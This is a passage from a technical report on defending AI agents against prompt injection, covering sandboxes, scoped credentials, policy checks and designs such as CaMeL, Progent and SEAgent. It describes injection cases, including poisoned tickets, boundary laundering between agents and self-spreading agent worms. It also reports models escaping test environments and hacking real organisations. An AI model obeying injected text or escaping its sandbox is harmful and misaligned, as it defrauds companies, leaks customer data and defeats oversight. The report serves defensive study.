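A company can also create a new environment for each task and destroy it afterwards. This removes anything the attacker installed there, along with altered settings and cached tokens. If the support agent handles 500 tickets a day in one environment and the third ticket contains an injection, the attacker may influence the remaining 497. With a fresh environment and a fresh model context for each ticket, the injection can only affect later tickets through something that persists after the task ends.

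Some data usually survives after an agent's environment is destroyed. A coding agent has to return its changes, and *Tracekit Box* lets them out only as a patch, with a separate decision on each file. Notes in the support agent's memory also survive, including any poisoned ones. The company should therefore decide what may leave each environment, who checks it and when it expires. It also has to send the logs elsewhere before destroying the environment, or it will lose the evidence of an attack.

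Starting 500 virtual machines a day at 300 milliseconds each takes only two and a half minutes of machine time, but loading the software and data that a task needs can take longer. *Readie* (2026) addresses this with snapshots, which are saved copies of an environment with common packages already in memory. For each script, the system chooses a snapshot by its expected start-up time and clones an isolated container from it. In a test with 15,000 scripts, this reduced both the start-up delay and the total running time. However, every clone inherits whatever is in its snapshot, so the company should build snapshots from clean sources and never save one from an environment that an agent has used.

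### What correct rules still let through

Separation addresses only some of the ways an agent can fail. Jing and colleagues divide isolation into five boundaries and classify each failure by where separation first breaks.

- The user–agent boundary keeps a user's text from gaining the authority of the system's own instructions.
- The agent–tool boundary keeps tool descriptions and results from steering the agent.
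- The agent–execution boundary leaves room to check a decision before it becomes an action.
- The agent–agent boundary keeps one agent's message from controlling another.
- The system–environment boundary separates the whole system from outside content and state.

Sandboxes and network rules act mainly at the execution and environment boundaries. A poisoned ticket compromises the agent earlier, when the model treats text from the ticket tool as an instruction. The hijacked agent can then do harm without leaving its sandbox or breaking a network rule.

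One way is to misuse a permitted connection, for example by sending false refund requests to the finance agent. Abdollahi and colleagues explicitly state that their system does not guarantee protection against the misuse of authorised services. The company might notice refunds without a matching order, or far more refunds than usual. Tighter network rules won't help, because legitimate requests use the same connection. The independent payment check from the previous section still works, and a daily limit caps the loss if that check fails.

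Data can also leave through an allowed service. The agent could paste customer records into a reply to the attacker's ticket, or upload them to the attacker's account at a storage provider that the company also uses. Ghosh says that his gateway restricts whom the agent may contact but doesn't check what it sends. Warning signs include unusually large uploads, replies that mention other customers, and account names that the company doesn't recognise. The allowlist should name the company's own storage account instead of the whole provider. Enforcing that may require a gateway that decrypts the traffic, which exposes private information to whoever runs the gateway.

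Zones can also share a component that connects them. Suppose every server in the data centre with 20 zones gets its software from one build system. There are still 95 percent fewer direct connections between ordinary servers, but an attacker who gets from one server into the build system can reach all 200 servers. To find such components, the company can remove one component at a time from its map and repeat the search. If a path between two zones disappears, the removed component was part of it.

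| Shared component | How a compromise crosses | Sign | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Package proxy, which downloads software for machines without internet access | A request carries data out, or a tampered package comes in | Requests for packages that no project uses | Serve approved packages from a local copy |
| Log store | Injected text from one zone reaches an agent that reads every zone's logs | A log-reading agent tries an action unrelated to its report | Treat log entries as untrusted and give that agent no other tools |
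| Build system, which turns source code into running programs | Altered code enters every zone that installs the result | A program that doesn't match its reviewed source code | Use separate, single-use builders and compare their output |

The package proxy is the easiest of these to overlook. An agent with no direct internet access still has an indirect connection if it can fetch things through the proxy, and Ghosh cites the Go programming language's proxy as an example of a host that can relay data further. Digitally signing each program isn't enough to protect the build system, because a compromised builder will sign whatever it builds. If two builders produce the same program and their outputs are compared, an attacker would have to compromise both in the same way to pass the check.

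### The October 2026 guidance on sandboxes

In October 2026, the US agencies NIST, NSA and CISA published *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training*. As background, Johnson (2026) reports in *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems* that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and other companies said over the summer that their models had escaped from test environments and hacked real organisations. The intrusion at Hugging Face was among the best-known cases. Johnson calls the document the government's most detailed guidance on securing test environments of this kind.

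The guidance is voluntary and is mainly for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents on long tasks with little supervision, although it says the practices "may also apply to deployers" of such agents. It describes its recommended technical controls briefly and gives no measurements of their effects, so they rest on expert judgement and the incidents that prompted them.

An ordinary company can use most of these controls. NIST, NSA and CISA recommend giving agents only the access their tasks need, using single-use infrastructure where possible, and limiting communication between agents to intended channels. They also recommend a strict allowlist where possible, with any necessary network access going through a monitored gateway. Both people and AI systems can test all of this before the agent goes live, but the agencies recommend using AI only where an action outside the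 agreed scope couldn't harm critical systems.

They also advise designers to expect agents to frequently find and exploit misconfigurations. A forgotten opening between two of a company's zones is therefore a weakness even if no employee would ever find it.

Other parts of the guidance matter less outside the laboratories, such as its emphasis on channels through which an agent could copy a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. A company that rents a model over the internet doesn't hold the weights, and if a company runs an open model on its own servers, anyone can usually download the weights anyway. The advice to give agents clear written limits applies to everyone, but a hijacked agent may ignore those limits.

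The strict allowlist is probably the easiest place for an ordinary company to start, because an agent like the one that answers tickets needs to reach only a few destinations. A research agent that has to browse the open web can't work with such a short list, so the company would do better to run each of that agent's tasks in a new environment that contains no customer data or internal credentials.

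## Limiting credentials and delegated access

Network rules and sandboxes offer little protection once an agent holds tokens for cloud services, because a thief can copy a token and use it from outside the company's network. Most of these tokens are bearer tokens, which the service accepts from anyone who presents them. *Beyond OAuth* (2026) points out that the service can't tell one request from another if the token permits both. In 2025, attackers used tokens stolen from the chatbot supplier Salesloft Drift to reach the systems of more than 700 organisations.

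The company therefore has to put limits on the credential itself.

### A separate identity for each agent

*AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026) is a draft by engineers from OpenAI, AWS, Okta and three other companies. It gives each agent exactly one identifier and a short-lived credential tied to a cryptographic key. It calls static API keys, the fixed strings that many tools still use as passwords, an "antipattern". Such keys usually last a long time, are hard to replace and don't establish who is using them. A working group of the IETF, which sets internet standards, has adopted the draft, but it isn't a standard yet.

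Shared accounts make a compromise harder to trace and contain. If the support agent, the finance agent and a nightly job all use one account and one of them leaks 4,000 customer records, the log shows only the account's name, and the company has to suspend all three to stop the leak.

Microsoft offers separate identities for AI agents in Entra, its login service for companies. Each identity can have a sponsor, the person or group accountable for the agent. The identities have no credentials of their own, so a template called a blueprint holds the credentials and obtains tokens for every agent based on it. If a company runs five sales assistants from one blueprint, an administrator can disable all five at once.

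The blueprint also concentrates risk. According to Microsoft, permissions granted to a blueprint pass to all its agents, so a permission that only the North American sales assistant needs could also go to the other four agents. An attacker who steals the blueprint's credential could presumably obtain tokens for any of the five.

Even when agents have separate identities, a log may not show which actions were theirs. Microsoft notes that the activity logs for Graph, its interface to company mail, files and other data, don't currently distinguish agents from other identities. An investigator has to combine them with the sign-in logs to identify which requests came from an agent.

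### How a user's authority reaches a sub-agent

OAuth is the usual way to let software act for a user without giving it the user's password. The user approves certain kinds of access, called scopes, and an authorisation server issues a token that lists them. "Read customers" might be one scope and "request refunds" another.

When an agent needs a token for its next step, it can exchange the one it has for a new one. *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*, by Jones, Nadalin and colleagues, defines the standard procedure. For example, if an employee asks a support agent to resolve a double charge, the agent could exchange its token for one that a sub-agent uses to search old orders.

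1. The employee signs in, and the support application receives a token with her scopes.
2. The support agent sends the authorisation server her token (the subject token) and its own (the actor token). It also states which service it wants to use and which scopes it needs.
3. The server checks both tokens and the company's policy. It then issues a new token that names the employee as the subject and the support agent as the actor.
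4. The sub-agent does the same with the support agent's new token and its own credential, asking only to read customers.
5. The customer database checks that the final token is meant for it, hasn't expired and includes the right scope.

| Holder | Scopes | Parties named in the token |
|---|---|---|
| Employee's application | Read customers, edit customers, request refunds | Employee |
| Support agent | Read customers, request refunds | Employee, with the support agent acting |
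| Sub-agent | Read customers | Employee, with the sub-agent acting and the support agent before it |

The three sets of permissions, $K_0$, $K_1$ and $K_2$, must satisfy $K_2 \subseteq K_1 \subseteq K_0$, a rule engineers call scope attenuation. An attacker who takes over the sub-agent can use the sub-agent's token to read customer records but not to request a refund.

If the agent sends only the employee's token, without an actor token, the database can record only the employee's identity and not the agent's. Jones and colleagues call this impersonation. The agent should also request a separate token for each service, because a single token for two scopes at three services grants both scopes at all three.

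Microsoft's *Agent OAuth flows* describes a token exchange with an extra step. The blueprint first uses its own credential to get a token that names a specific agent, and the agent presents that token together with the user's. Entra rejects the exchange if the user's token was meant for another service or if the blueprint's token doesn't match the agent. Someone who has stolen only the user's token can't complete the exchange.

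### Why the authority may not shrink

The standard exchange does not require scopes to get narrower. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) notes that a client may request and receive broader scopes than an intermediary in the chain held. In the example, the sub-agent could request permission to edit customer records, and only the company's policy on the authorisation server would stop it.

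Writing that policy is easy if one server issues every token and all services use the same scope names. It is harder across companies because, according to *AI Identity* (2026), services lack a shared vocabulary for comparing scopes. A program therefore can't tell whether one service's "view accounts" grants more access than another's "read customers".

*Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025) suggests token exchange where one central server manages access, and token formats called Macaroons and Biscuits for more decentralized networks. With these formats, an agent can add restrictions to a token before passing it on, and the cryptography prevents the next holder from removing them. The agent does this without contacting the server, so the server has no record of the handover.

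The list of actors in a token is of limited use for security. Jones and colleagues require services to base access decisions only on the token's main contents and the current actor. Earlier actors are listed only for information, so a database that follows the standard can't refuse a request because an earlier actor was an agent the company now distrusts. *Cryptographically Verifiable Actor Chains for OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (Prasad, Krishnan and colleagues, 2026) proposes common rules for preserving and validating the chain of actors, but it is also still a draft.

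Even a token with correctly reduced permissions can allow a harmful combination of actions. *Bounded Agents* gives the example of a token that allows an agent to read documents and send email, but does not prevent it from emailing a confidential document to a stranger.

### Ninety days or fifteen minutes

Suppose a thief copies the support agent's token just after the server issues it, and the customer database releases at most 50 records an hour to the agent. If the token is valid for 90 days, the thief can take up to 108,000 records ($2{,}160 \text{ hours} \times 50$), more than half of the company's 200,000. If it is valid for 15 minutes, the thief can take about 12 at a steady rate ($0.25 \text{ hours} \times 50$), or 50 if the database releases the whole hour's allowance at once.

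| What the thief has | Time of use | Records exposed at a steady rate |
|---|---|---|
| 90-day access token | 2,160 hours | 108,000 |
| 15-minute access token | 15 minutes | About 12 |
| 15-minute access token and the means to renew it for 90 days | 2,160 hours | 108,000 |
| The same, but the company stops renewal after 3 days | 72 hours | 3,600 |

The third row matters most because applications commonly receive a refresh token, a second credential that they trade for new access tokens when the old ones expire. Microsoft's access tokens last an hour by default, and an application can renew them without the user noticing. A thief who can also renew tokens gets the full 108,000 records by doing so every 15 minutes.

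The loss could be even worse if the database applies the 50-record limit to each token instead of each agent. Each renewal would then reset the limit, so the thief could take 200 records an hour and empty the database in 1,000 hours, or about six weeks.

According to the IETF's 2025 guidance on OAuth security, refresh tokens are an attractive target because they represent everything the user granted to the application. The guidance describes two defences for applications that can't keep a secret, such as phone apps. The server can tie the refresh token to a key, or it can replace the token at every use. With replacement, if a thief and the real application both use the same token, it will already be invalid the second time. The server can't tell which of them is the thief, so it cancels the current token and the application has to ask for access again. If the real application has stopped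 running, the server won't detect the theft because only the thief is using the token.

An agent on a company server can usually store a secret securely, and OAuth requires such an agent to prove its identity when it renews its access token. Someone who steals the refresh token therefore needs the secret too, so the two shouldn't be stored in the same file.

Changing the password may not end an application's access. According to Microsoft, tokens held by this kind of application remain valid when the user changes the password or an administrator resets it in the Azure portal, although a reset in the Entra admin centre revokes them. The IETF guidance permits servers to revoke refresh tokens after a password change but doesn't require it.

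Old integrations can keep such access for years. When *Changes to the Token Lifetime Defaults in Azure AD* (Simons, 2017) announced new defaults for Microsoft's login service, refresh tokens for these applications lasted until someone revoked them. A limit on inactivity ends access for an integration that has stopped running, but not for a forgotten one that still copies data every night, which is more dangerous.

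Short token lifetimes limit how long a thief who has only the access token can use it. They don't stop an attacker who has hijacked the agent through malicious instructions in a ticket, because the company's own software will keep renewing the token for as long as the agent runs.

### Tying a token to its holder

The simplest way to make a copied token useless elsewhere is to accept it only from known network addresses. *The Salesloft incident* (Okta, 2025) reports that attackers tried a stolen Drift token on Okta's Salesforce account and failed because they connected from an unauthorised address. Okta sells identity software and is describing its own success, but the control that stopped the attackers was an address restriction that Salesforce offers its customers. This is only one case, but it is fairly convincing because the token was apparently valid.

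The restriction works only if the vendor publishes the addresses it connects from and the cloud service lets customers restrict access by address. Okta's *First Drift, now Gainsight* (2025) says that Drift had published its addresses, so customers could have listed them before the attack. Okta also complains that many cloud services don't offer address restrictions.

Okta's own login service checks the network address only during the first sign-in, so later renewals can come from anywhere. Administrators who know about this gap can configure Okta to refuse renewals from unauthorised networks.

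A stronger method ties the token to a cryptographic key. The agent proves with each request that it holds the key, so a thief who has only the token can't use it. The IETF guidance names two methods already in use, mutual TLS and DPoP. It also warns that they fail if the thief takes the key along with the token, which is likely when both are on a machine the attacker controls. Keeping the key in a hardware module stops the attacker from copying it, but they can still use it while they control the machine.

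Each token should also name the one service it is for. If an attacker breaks into the ticket system and finds the agent's token there, the customer database will reject it.

### Approval and revocation

Some actions justify interrupting a person for approval. Kasselman and colleagues describe how an authorisation server can withhold a token and ask the user to approve or refuse the action on their phone, for example when the agent attempts an unusually large refund. They insist that a click inside the agent's interface is not authorisation by itself, which makes sense because a compromised agent might control what that interface displays. They acknowledge that the existing protocol doesn't fit well when the need for approval arises halfway through a task.

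An approval should cover only the action that the person saw. The draft recommends using transaction tokens within the refund service, which can carry details such as the amount. If a token includes the amount, a thief who finds it in a log can't reuse it for a larger refund.

Revocation cancels access before it expires, and how quickly it takes effect depends on how services check tokens. If a service checks each token with the authorisation server, a revoked token stops working at the next request. Checking only the token's signature locally is faster but doesn't detect revocation, so a stolen 90-day token could keep working for weeks after it was revoked. With 15-minute tokens, access ends within 15 minutes once the company stops renewing them.

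The draft recommends that services respond faster by subscribing to security signals, such as a notice that a session has ended, and no longer using any stored tokens and decisions those signals affect.

Delegation complicates this because Jones and colleagues' design doesn't link an employee's token to the tokens her agents obtain with it. Cancelling her token therefore doesn't automatically cancel theirs. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) describes VERA, a system that cancels a single link in the chain of delegation. A shared agent keeps its access as long as another valid path leads to it. For example, if the company cuts the link from the support agent to the finance agent, the finance agent can still serve procurement.

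### Keeping the secret away from the agent

A credential broker holds the secret outside the agent's environment and attaches it to approved requests, so the agent can use the access but has no secret to leak. A broker is a practical way to meet Kasselman and colleagues' requirement that credentials never be exposed to the model.

Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* explains why the company, which develops the Claude models, moved to this design. In its first version, the code that Claude wrote ran in the same container as the credentials. A prompt injection only had to get Claude to read its own environment to expose the tokens, and an attacker who had them could start new, unrestricted sessions. The engineers considered narrowing the tokens' scopes but didn't want to rely on that, because limiting a token means guessing what the model can't do with it, and the models keep improving.

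Anthropic now keeps tokens for outside tools in a vault. Claude sends its request to a proxy, which identifies the session, fetches the matching credential from the vault and calls the service. For code repositories, Anthropic uses the token while setting up the sandbox and connects it to Git, so that Claude can fetch and send code without handling the token. Anthropic doesn't explain this connection in detail. In an ordinary Git setup, any program in the same environment can read a token saved in the repository's settings, so a company copying the idea should check where the token ends up.

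Anthropic's documentation for Claude in Slack channels describes the proxy's rules more fully. Each request has one of three outcomes:

- If it matches a credential rule, the proxy attaches the credential and sends it.
- If it matches only the list of allowed sites, the proxy sends it without a credential.
- If it matches neither, the proxy blocks it.

An administrator can restrict a credential to one host, one part of a site or read-only requests. Claude uses its own service accounts in channels, so the company can distinguish Claude's actions from those of employees.

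These are the developer's descriptions of its own products, and they include no test results. The principle behind the design is sound, since an attacker can't copy a secret that the sandbox doesn't contain. But like the network rules, the design doesn't stop a hijacked support agent from sending false refund requests. The vault also becomes a very valuable target, because it holds the credentials of many agents.

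### Do tight scopes break useful agents?

Limiting an agent's access in advance is difficult because companies buy agents to handle work nobody planned in detail. An agent that can't open a record it needs will fail, and its owner will probably give it broad access to stop the complaints. Kasselman and colleagues leave open how to translate a task into a list of permissions, which is the hardest part of deciding what an agent may access.

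Finer scopes don't fully solve this. *Beyond OAuth* notes that a scope can permit transfers in general but can't limit permission to a transfer of $100 to Bob. A newer standard lets a scope include such values, but each call then needs its own scope, which comes close to asking the user to confirm every step. Some values also aren't known in advance, such as a quarter of a bank account's balance.

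If the support agent handles 500 tickets a day with three calls each, and a person spends ten seconds confirming each call, approvals take more than four hours a day. People working through 1,500 requests will also stop reading them. If approval is required only for large refunds, and 2 percent of tickets involve one, reviewers have ten decisions a day and can spend a full minute on each.

Removing whole categories of access is much easier to justify than requiring approval for every call. A support agent doesn't need to edit source code, for example, so removing that permission doesn't make it less useful. In less clear cases, the company can start with a narrow set of permissions and let the agent request temporary additions. An attacker could make the same request through the agent, so the person deciding should check the original ticket instead of relying on the agent's explanation.

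## Checking actions, data flows and messages between agents

A hijacked support agent with narrow permissions can still send the finance agent a fraudulent refund request. The support agent's token is valid, the network allows the connection, and the agent is allowed to request refunds. To stop the refund, the company has to examine the request itself, including where its details came from.

### Why a second model is a weak barrier

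A second model can review each refund by reading the ticket and the support agent's explanation, then approving or rejecting the request. This will catch some attacks, but an attacker who can write text for the agent can usually write text for the reviewer too. *Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems* (Ji, Wu and colleagues, 2026) cites studies in which attackers fooled trained detectors and compromised the defending model.

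Two models also give less protection than you would expect from their separate error rates. If an injection fools the agent and the reviewer 10 percent of the time each, and their errors are independent, it fools both 1 percent of the time. If the same wording fools both, that rate could be as high as 10 percent.

Security instructions in the prompt have a similar weakness. Pirch and colleagues point out that these instructions work only through the model, so later text can override them. They compare the model to an untrusted user of an operating system, and the software around the model to the kernel, which controls which requests are carried out.

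In a policy check, ordinary code outside the model decides whether a proposed action is allowed. For a refund, the code could require that the order exists, that it belongs to the customer who filed the ticket, that the company hasn't already refunded it, and that the amount doesn't exceed the price paid. The code looks up these facts in the order database and ignores the agent's explanation, so no wording in a ticket can make it approve a refund that fails these conditions. It can still approve a dishonest claim, because a customer who lies about a missing parcel can meet all four.

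### A test with a compromised reviewer

Safin and colleagues, whose forged approvals appeared earlier, compared the two kinds of check in a pipeline of four agents. A supervisor, which is ordinary code, passes each task to a researcher, a validator that reviews the proposed action, and an executor that carries it out. The executor works on a database of 1,000 email headers from Enron, a collapsed energy company whose internal mail is public. The 60 tasks, 24 of them unsafe, cover 13 types of action. The team ran them with three random seeds.

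To poison the agents' shared memory, researchers replaced the validator with a routine that forged approvals. All of the unsafe actions ran when the executor did not check authorisation, and none ran when it did, even though the validator remained compromised in every trial.

The authorisation has two parts: a signed, single-use token tied to the task, and a policy check that independently determines whether the action is permitted. The researchers tested each part alone against an attacker who had the signing key. The token check stopped nothing, because the attacker could sign forged approvals, while the policy check stopped every unsafe action. A valid signature shows that someone with the key approved the action, but not that the action is permissible. Tokens may still stop an attacker who doesn't have the key, but this comparison didn't test that. It also used only one seed.

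The policy in the main experiment copied the labels that the researchers used to mark tasks as safe or unsafe, so it couldn't make a mistake. They therefore wrote a second policy, a short list of permitted actions and data that didn't use the labels, and it also stopped every unsafe action. But they wrote the tasks and both policies themselves, and the second policy matched the labels on all 60 tasks. A company has to write rules for requests it hasn't seen yet, and this test doesn't measure how often those rules would be wrong.

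When a retrieved document contained a fake approval, the validator in the pipeline with authorisation blocked 49 percent of legitimate tasks, compared with the 59 percent reported earlier for the pipeline without it. The difference is probably due to chance, because the authorisation step only acts on requests that the validator has already approved.

The researchers then added a filter, another call to the same model that removes claims of prior approval before the validator sees them. The number of legitimate tasks blocked fell from about 18 of the 36 to about 3, or 7 percent. But with the suspicious claims gone, the validator approved about 4 percent of the unsafe tasks, up from none. The policy check caught all of them. The filter therefore helps legitimate work proceed, but the company still needs the policy check after it.

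Every agent that called a model used Gemma 4, and the planted approvals were easy to spot. A subtler injection might get past the filter more often.

### How much zero failures can prove

A test with no failures doesn't show that the failure rate is zero. Suppose a fraction $q$ of unsafe requests would get through. The chance of seeing no failures in $n$ independent tests is $(1-q)^n$. The largest $q$ that is compatible with a clean result at 95 percent confidence is the one that makes this chance 5 percent:

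$$q = 1 - 0.05^{1/n}$$

Zero failures in 24 independent tests of unsafe tasks is compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 12 percent, at 95 percent confidence. To bound the rate at 1 percent with the same confidence, a tester needs 299 tests without a failure, since $\ln 0.05 / \ln 0.99 \approx 298.1$.

A policy check gives the same answer whenever it receives the same request, so running the same 24 tasks three times doesn't provide 72 independent tests. Testers can learn more about the rule by sending new and more varied requests. An engineer can also read the rules and look for gaps, which isn't possible with a reviewing model.

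The calculation also assumes that the test requests resemble the real ones. An attacker who searches for a gap will find it much sooner than random testing would.

### Tracking where data came from

Checking an action against a rule often doesn't reveal whether an attacker chose the details. In the poisoned invoice case, paying a new bank account is correct if the supplier really has changed banks, so the system also needs to check whether the account number came from the supplier's verified record or from an attachment.

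Information-flow control keeps track of this by labelling data. Let $L(x) = 1$ if a value $x$ comes from an untrusted source and $L(x) = 0$ if it doesn't. Any value that software computes from $x$ and $y$ then gets the label

$$L(f(x, y)) = \max(L(x), L(y)).$$

A summary of a customer's ticket is as untrusted as the ticket itself. A policy can forbid an agent from using data labelled as untrusted to choose a sensitive action or its critical details, such as who receives a payment.

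This is hard to apply to an ordinary agent because the model processes everything in one context. Once it has read a single untrusted ticket, all its later output would be labelled untrusted, and a strict policy would block nearly everything it tried to do. In April 2023, Willison proposed the dual LLM pattern to avoid this problem. One model plans and can use tools but never reads untrusted text, which goes instead to a second model that has no tools.

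CaMeL, which Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues introduced in 2025, is a working implementation of this pattern. With CaMeL, the procurement agent would handle invoices as follows.

1. The clerk asks the agent to pay the week's invoices. The planning model sees only this request and descriptions of the tools. It writes a short program that reads each invoice, looks up the matching purchase order, and pays the supplier if the amounts agree.
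2. An interpreter, which is software that executes the program line by line, fetches the invoices. It stores them as variables whose contents the planning model never sees.
3. When the program needs the amount from an invoice, the interpreter gives the invoice to the quarantined model, which has no tools. The white text might make this model return a false amount, but it can't make it send a payment.
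4. The interpreter records where each value came from and who may read it, and attaches the same information to anything derived from that value.
5. Before each tool call, a policy checks the values going into it. For example, it could allow a payment only if the account number came from the finance system's supplier record.

The white text can't add a step that changes the bank details, because the planning model finished the program before any model read the invoice. Researchers call this property control-flow integrity. It doesn't protect the data within a step, though. If the planning model had written a program that takes the account number from the invoice, only the policy in step 5 would stop the money from going to the attacker.

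### What CaMeL achieves and what it costs

Researchers usually test CaMeL on AgentDojo, a benchmark with 97 ordinary tasks and 35 attack goals in simulated office, banking, chat and travel systems. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) reports that CaMeL eliminated nearly all the attacks in this benchmark. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (Tallam and Miller, 2025) reports that the agents completed 67 percent of the tasks.

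In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) tested CaMeL with newer models. One of them, Shumailov, also helped create CaMeL. They split each AgentDojo agent into a coordinator and two to four specialists, and made 949 attacks on each of five models. They also tested multi-CaMeL, their own extension for systems with several agents. The table gives the share of attacks that succeeded.

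| Model | No CaMeL | CaMeL in each agent | Multi-CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1% | 0.5% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6% | 0.4% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 2.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Average | 12.9% | 0.2% | 0.0% |

The researchers give each zero in the table a 95 percent interval that reaches 0.4 percent. That treats the 949 attacks as independent, but they are combinations of the same 97 tasks and 35 goals, so the real uncertainty is larger. GPT-5.5 resisted every attack even without CaMeL, so the benchmark can't show whether CaMeL helps that model. The researchers warn against reading this result as immunity, because in a large public competition, attackers who adapted to their target had some success against every leading model.

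CaMeL makes agents less useful. Peters-Gill and colleagues tested it on 112 tasks from AssetOpsBench, a benchmark of industrial maintenance work, and found that it lowered the success rate by 21.6 percentage points on average. The loss was 13.4 points for the two strongest models, GPT-5.5 and Fable 5. Most failures happened because the planning model had to commit to a program before seeing any data. For example, if an invoice refers to a price list in another file, an ordinary agent can open that file, but a CaMeL agent can do so only if its program allowed for it.

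Tallam and Miller, of the security company SentinelAI, add practical objections to CaMeL. It roughly doubles the number of model calls, and they estimate that a task with ten emails could take more than ten seconds. A large company may have to maintain policies for hundreds of tools. CaMeL also trusts the user's request, so it fails if an employee pastes in text that an attacker wrote. Information can leak through the pattern of a program's actions too. For example, if a program repeats a harmless request once for every unpaid invoice, anyone who sees the requests can count the unpaid invoices.

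One paper suggests strict checks for irreversible actions such as wire transfers and lighter ones for reading open data. This seems sensible, but the paper doesn't test it with CaMeL.

*CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) extended the design to agents that operate a computer by looking at the screen and clicking. Since the planning model can't see the screen, it has to plan for many possible situations in advance. Its programs contained about 41 tool calls and 40 branches on average, compared with about 5 tool calls and 4 branches on AgentDojo. The protected agents kept up to 57 percent of the performance of leading models.

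The same researchers also found that the design is vulnerable to an attack they call branch steering. The attacker can't add a step to the program but can influence which existing steps run. In one test, the program included a legitimate step for closing cookie notices, and an advertisement made to look like such a notice got the agent to click through to the attacker's site.

### When one agent's data becomes another's instructions

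Protecting each agent separately with CaMeL doesn't protect the whole system. Peters-Gill and colleagues showed this in a system with a coordinator, a database agent and a notification agent, each running CaMeL. A user asked the system to send a summary of job applicants to a colleague on Slack. The database contained an injected instruction to send the data to an outside email address.

The database agent and the coordinator both treated the database's contents as untrusted, and neither changed its program. The coordinator then put the summary into its request to the notification agent, which treats whatever the coordinator sends as instructions from its user. The notification agent's planning model therefore treated the injected text as a trusted request and added a step that emailed the applicants' details to the attacker. The researchers call this boundary laundering, and every successful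 attack in the table's middle column worked this way.

The problem also occurs in other arrangements. The paper proves that if agents can use each other as tools and one of them reads untrusted data, there is some request for which that data will reach another agent's instructions. The proof assumes that agents can pass on what their tools return, which is usually the reason for having several agents.

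In Multi-CaMeL, each message between agents has two parts, an instruction and data. The receiving agent's planning model reads the instruction but can't read the data, which is passed separately as variables and keeps its labels. The interpreter rejects any instruction that depends on a tool's output. In the Slack example, the instruction would be to send the supplied content to the supplied recipient, and the notification agent would never interpret the summary as a request.

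On AssetOpsBench, this lowered task success by another 3.2 percentage points on average, and by less than 1 point for the two strongest models. The current interpreter can miss some indirect dependencies, for example when untrusted data determines whether the program changes a variable. The design also covers only agents arranged in a tree, where each agent receives requests from a single parent. It doesn't yet cover agents that share memory or message each other freely.

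### Rules for tool calls and labels for whole systems

CaMeL requires a company to rebuild its agents around a planning model and an interpreter. Progent (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) instead places a check between an existing agent and its tools. The check applies rules, each of which names a tool and limits the values the agent can give it. For one ticket, the rules might let the support agent look up customer 4471 and request a refund of up to $80 on that customer's order, and block everything else.

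A model writes the initial rules from the user's request and proposes changes as the agent learns more. This would be risky if the model could grant permissions freely, since it might read an injection too. A solver, which is a program that tests logical conditions, therefore compares the old policy $P$ with the proposed policy $P'$. If $A(P)$ is the set of tool calls that $P$ allows, the change takes effect automatically only when

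$$A(P') \subseteq A(P).$$

A change that allows any new call needs approval. Only 6 percent of the changes on AgentDojo needed it, so a person could realistically review those.

Progent reduced the success rate of attacks from 39.9 to 1.0 percent on the AgentDojo benchmark and from 70.3 to 3.9 percent on ASB. In these tests, Shi and colleagues approved every change automatically, which is the least secure setting. Most failures on ASB involved malicious tools whose names and descriptions closely resembled those of legitimate ones. When a person reviewed the initial rules and every expansion, no attack succeeded.

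*Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) criticises Progent for depending on people to write correct policies, which they often fail to do, and warns that malicious tool results could lead it to loosen its own rules. The solver detects when a change loosens the rules, but the approver has to refuse it. Progent also doesn't stop harmful text in an allowed call. If the support agent may write anything in a reply to a customer, the rules won't prevent it from including another customer's address.

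Ji and colleagues apply an older method, mandatory access control, in which an administrator sets rules that neither users nor agents can change. Their system, SEAgent, gives every agent, tool and database a fixed label, records how information moves between them, and checks each path against the rules. A company could label customer tickets as untrusted and payments as sensitive, and require a person's approval whenever information from a ticket leads to a payment. The rule would still apply if a support agent read the ticket and asked a finance agent to pay, because SEAgent tracks information across agents.

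The researchers illustrate the need for such rules with an agent that controls a smart home. A guest wasn't allowed to open the front door but could leave messages for the owner. When the owner asked the agent to read the messages, an instruction in one of them could get the agent to open the door, even though its model had been specially trained to resist injections.

SEAgent stopped every attack in its tests, including poisoned databases and confused deputies, and completed about as many legitimate tasks as an unprotected agent. These results assume that the tools come from a trusted supplier and that the labels are correct.

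| Design | What it checks | What the company has to provide | What can still get through |
|---|---|---|---|
| CaMeL | The planned steps and the origin of data | A rebuilt agent and policies for its tools | False data that steers the agent between planned steps |
| Progent | Each tool call and its values | A check in front of the tools and someone to approve expansions | Harmful content in an allowed call |
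| SEAgent | Paths from data sources to tools, across agents | Labels for every agent, tool and database | Attacks through a tampered tool or a wrong label |

The results don't show which design is safest, because the teams used different models and attacks. For the support agent, fixed rules on refunds are the easiest first step and need no new architecture. CaMeL's overhead is easier to justify for an agent that makes large payments in a predictable sequence of steps.

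### How a compromise spreads through messages

Text that hijacks one agent can also make that agent pass the text on to others. Morris II, a 2024 experiment with email assistants, was an early demonstration. *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (2026) reports that each assistant that processed a malicious email leaked data and forwarded the same text to the next assistant.

Zhang, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *AgentWorm*, tested a more persistent attack on OpenClaw, an open-source agent that people run on their own machines and connect to chat services. They ran 2,250 trials with five models on an isolated network, starting each trial with one agent they had infected. They counted a trial as a success only if the next agent stayed infected after a restart, carried out a harmful action and then passed the infection on. The attack succeeded in 63 percent of trials, from 40 percent with the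 most resistant model to 84 percent with the least resistant.

Infections spread through chains of up to five agents, the longest tested. When agents had to paraphrase the malicious text, it gradually became less effective and spread through fewer agents. Some agents refused to carry out the harmful action but still spread the infection, so a company that checks only for harmful actions would miss these agents.

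The trials used default settings. OpenClaw's own sandbox stopped the attack completely, but none of the public configurations the researchers examined had the necessary controls switched on.

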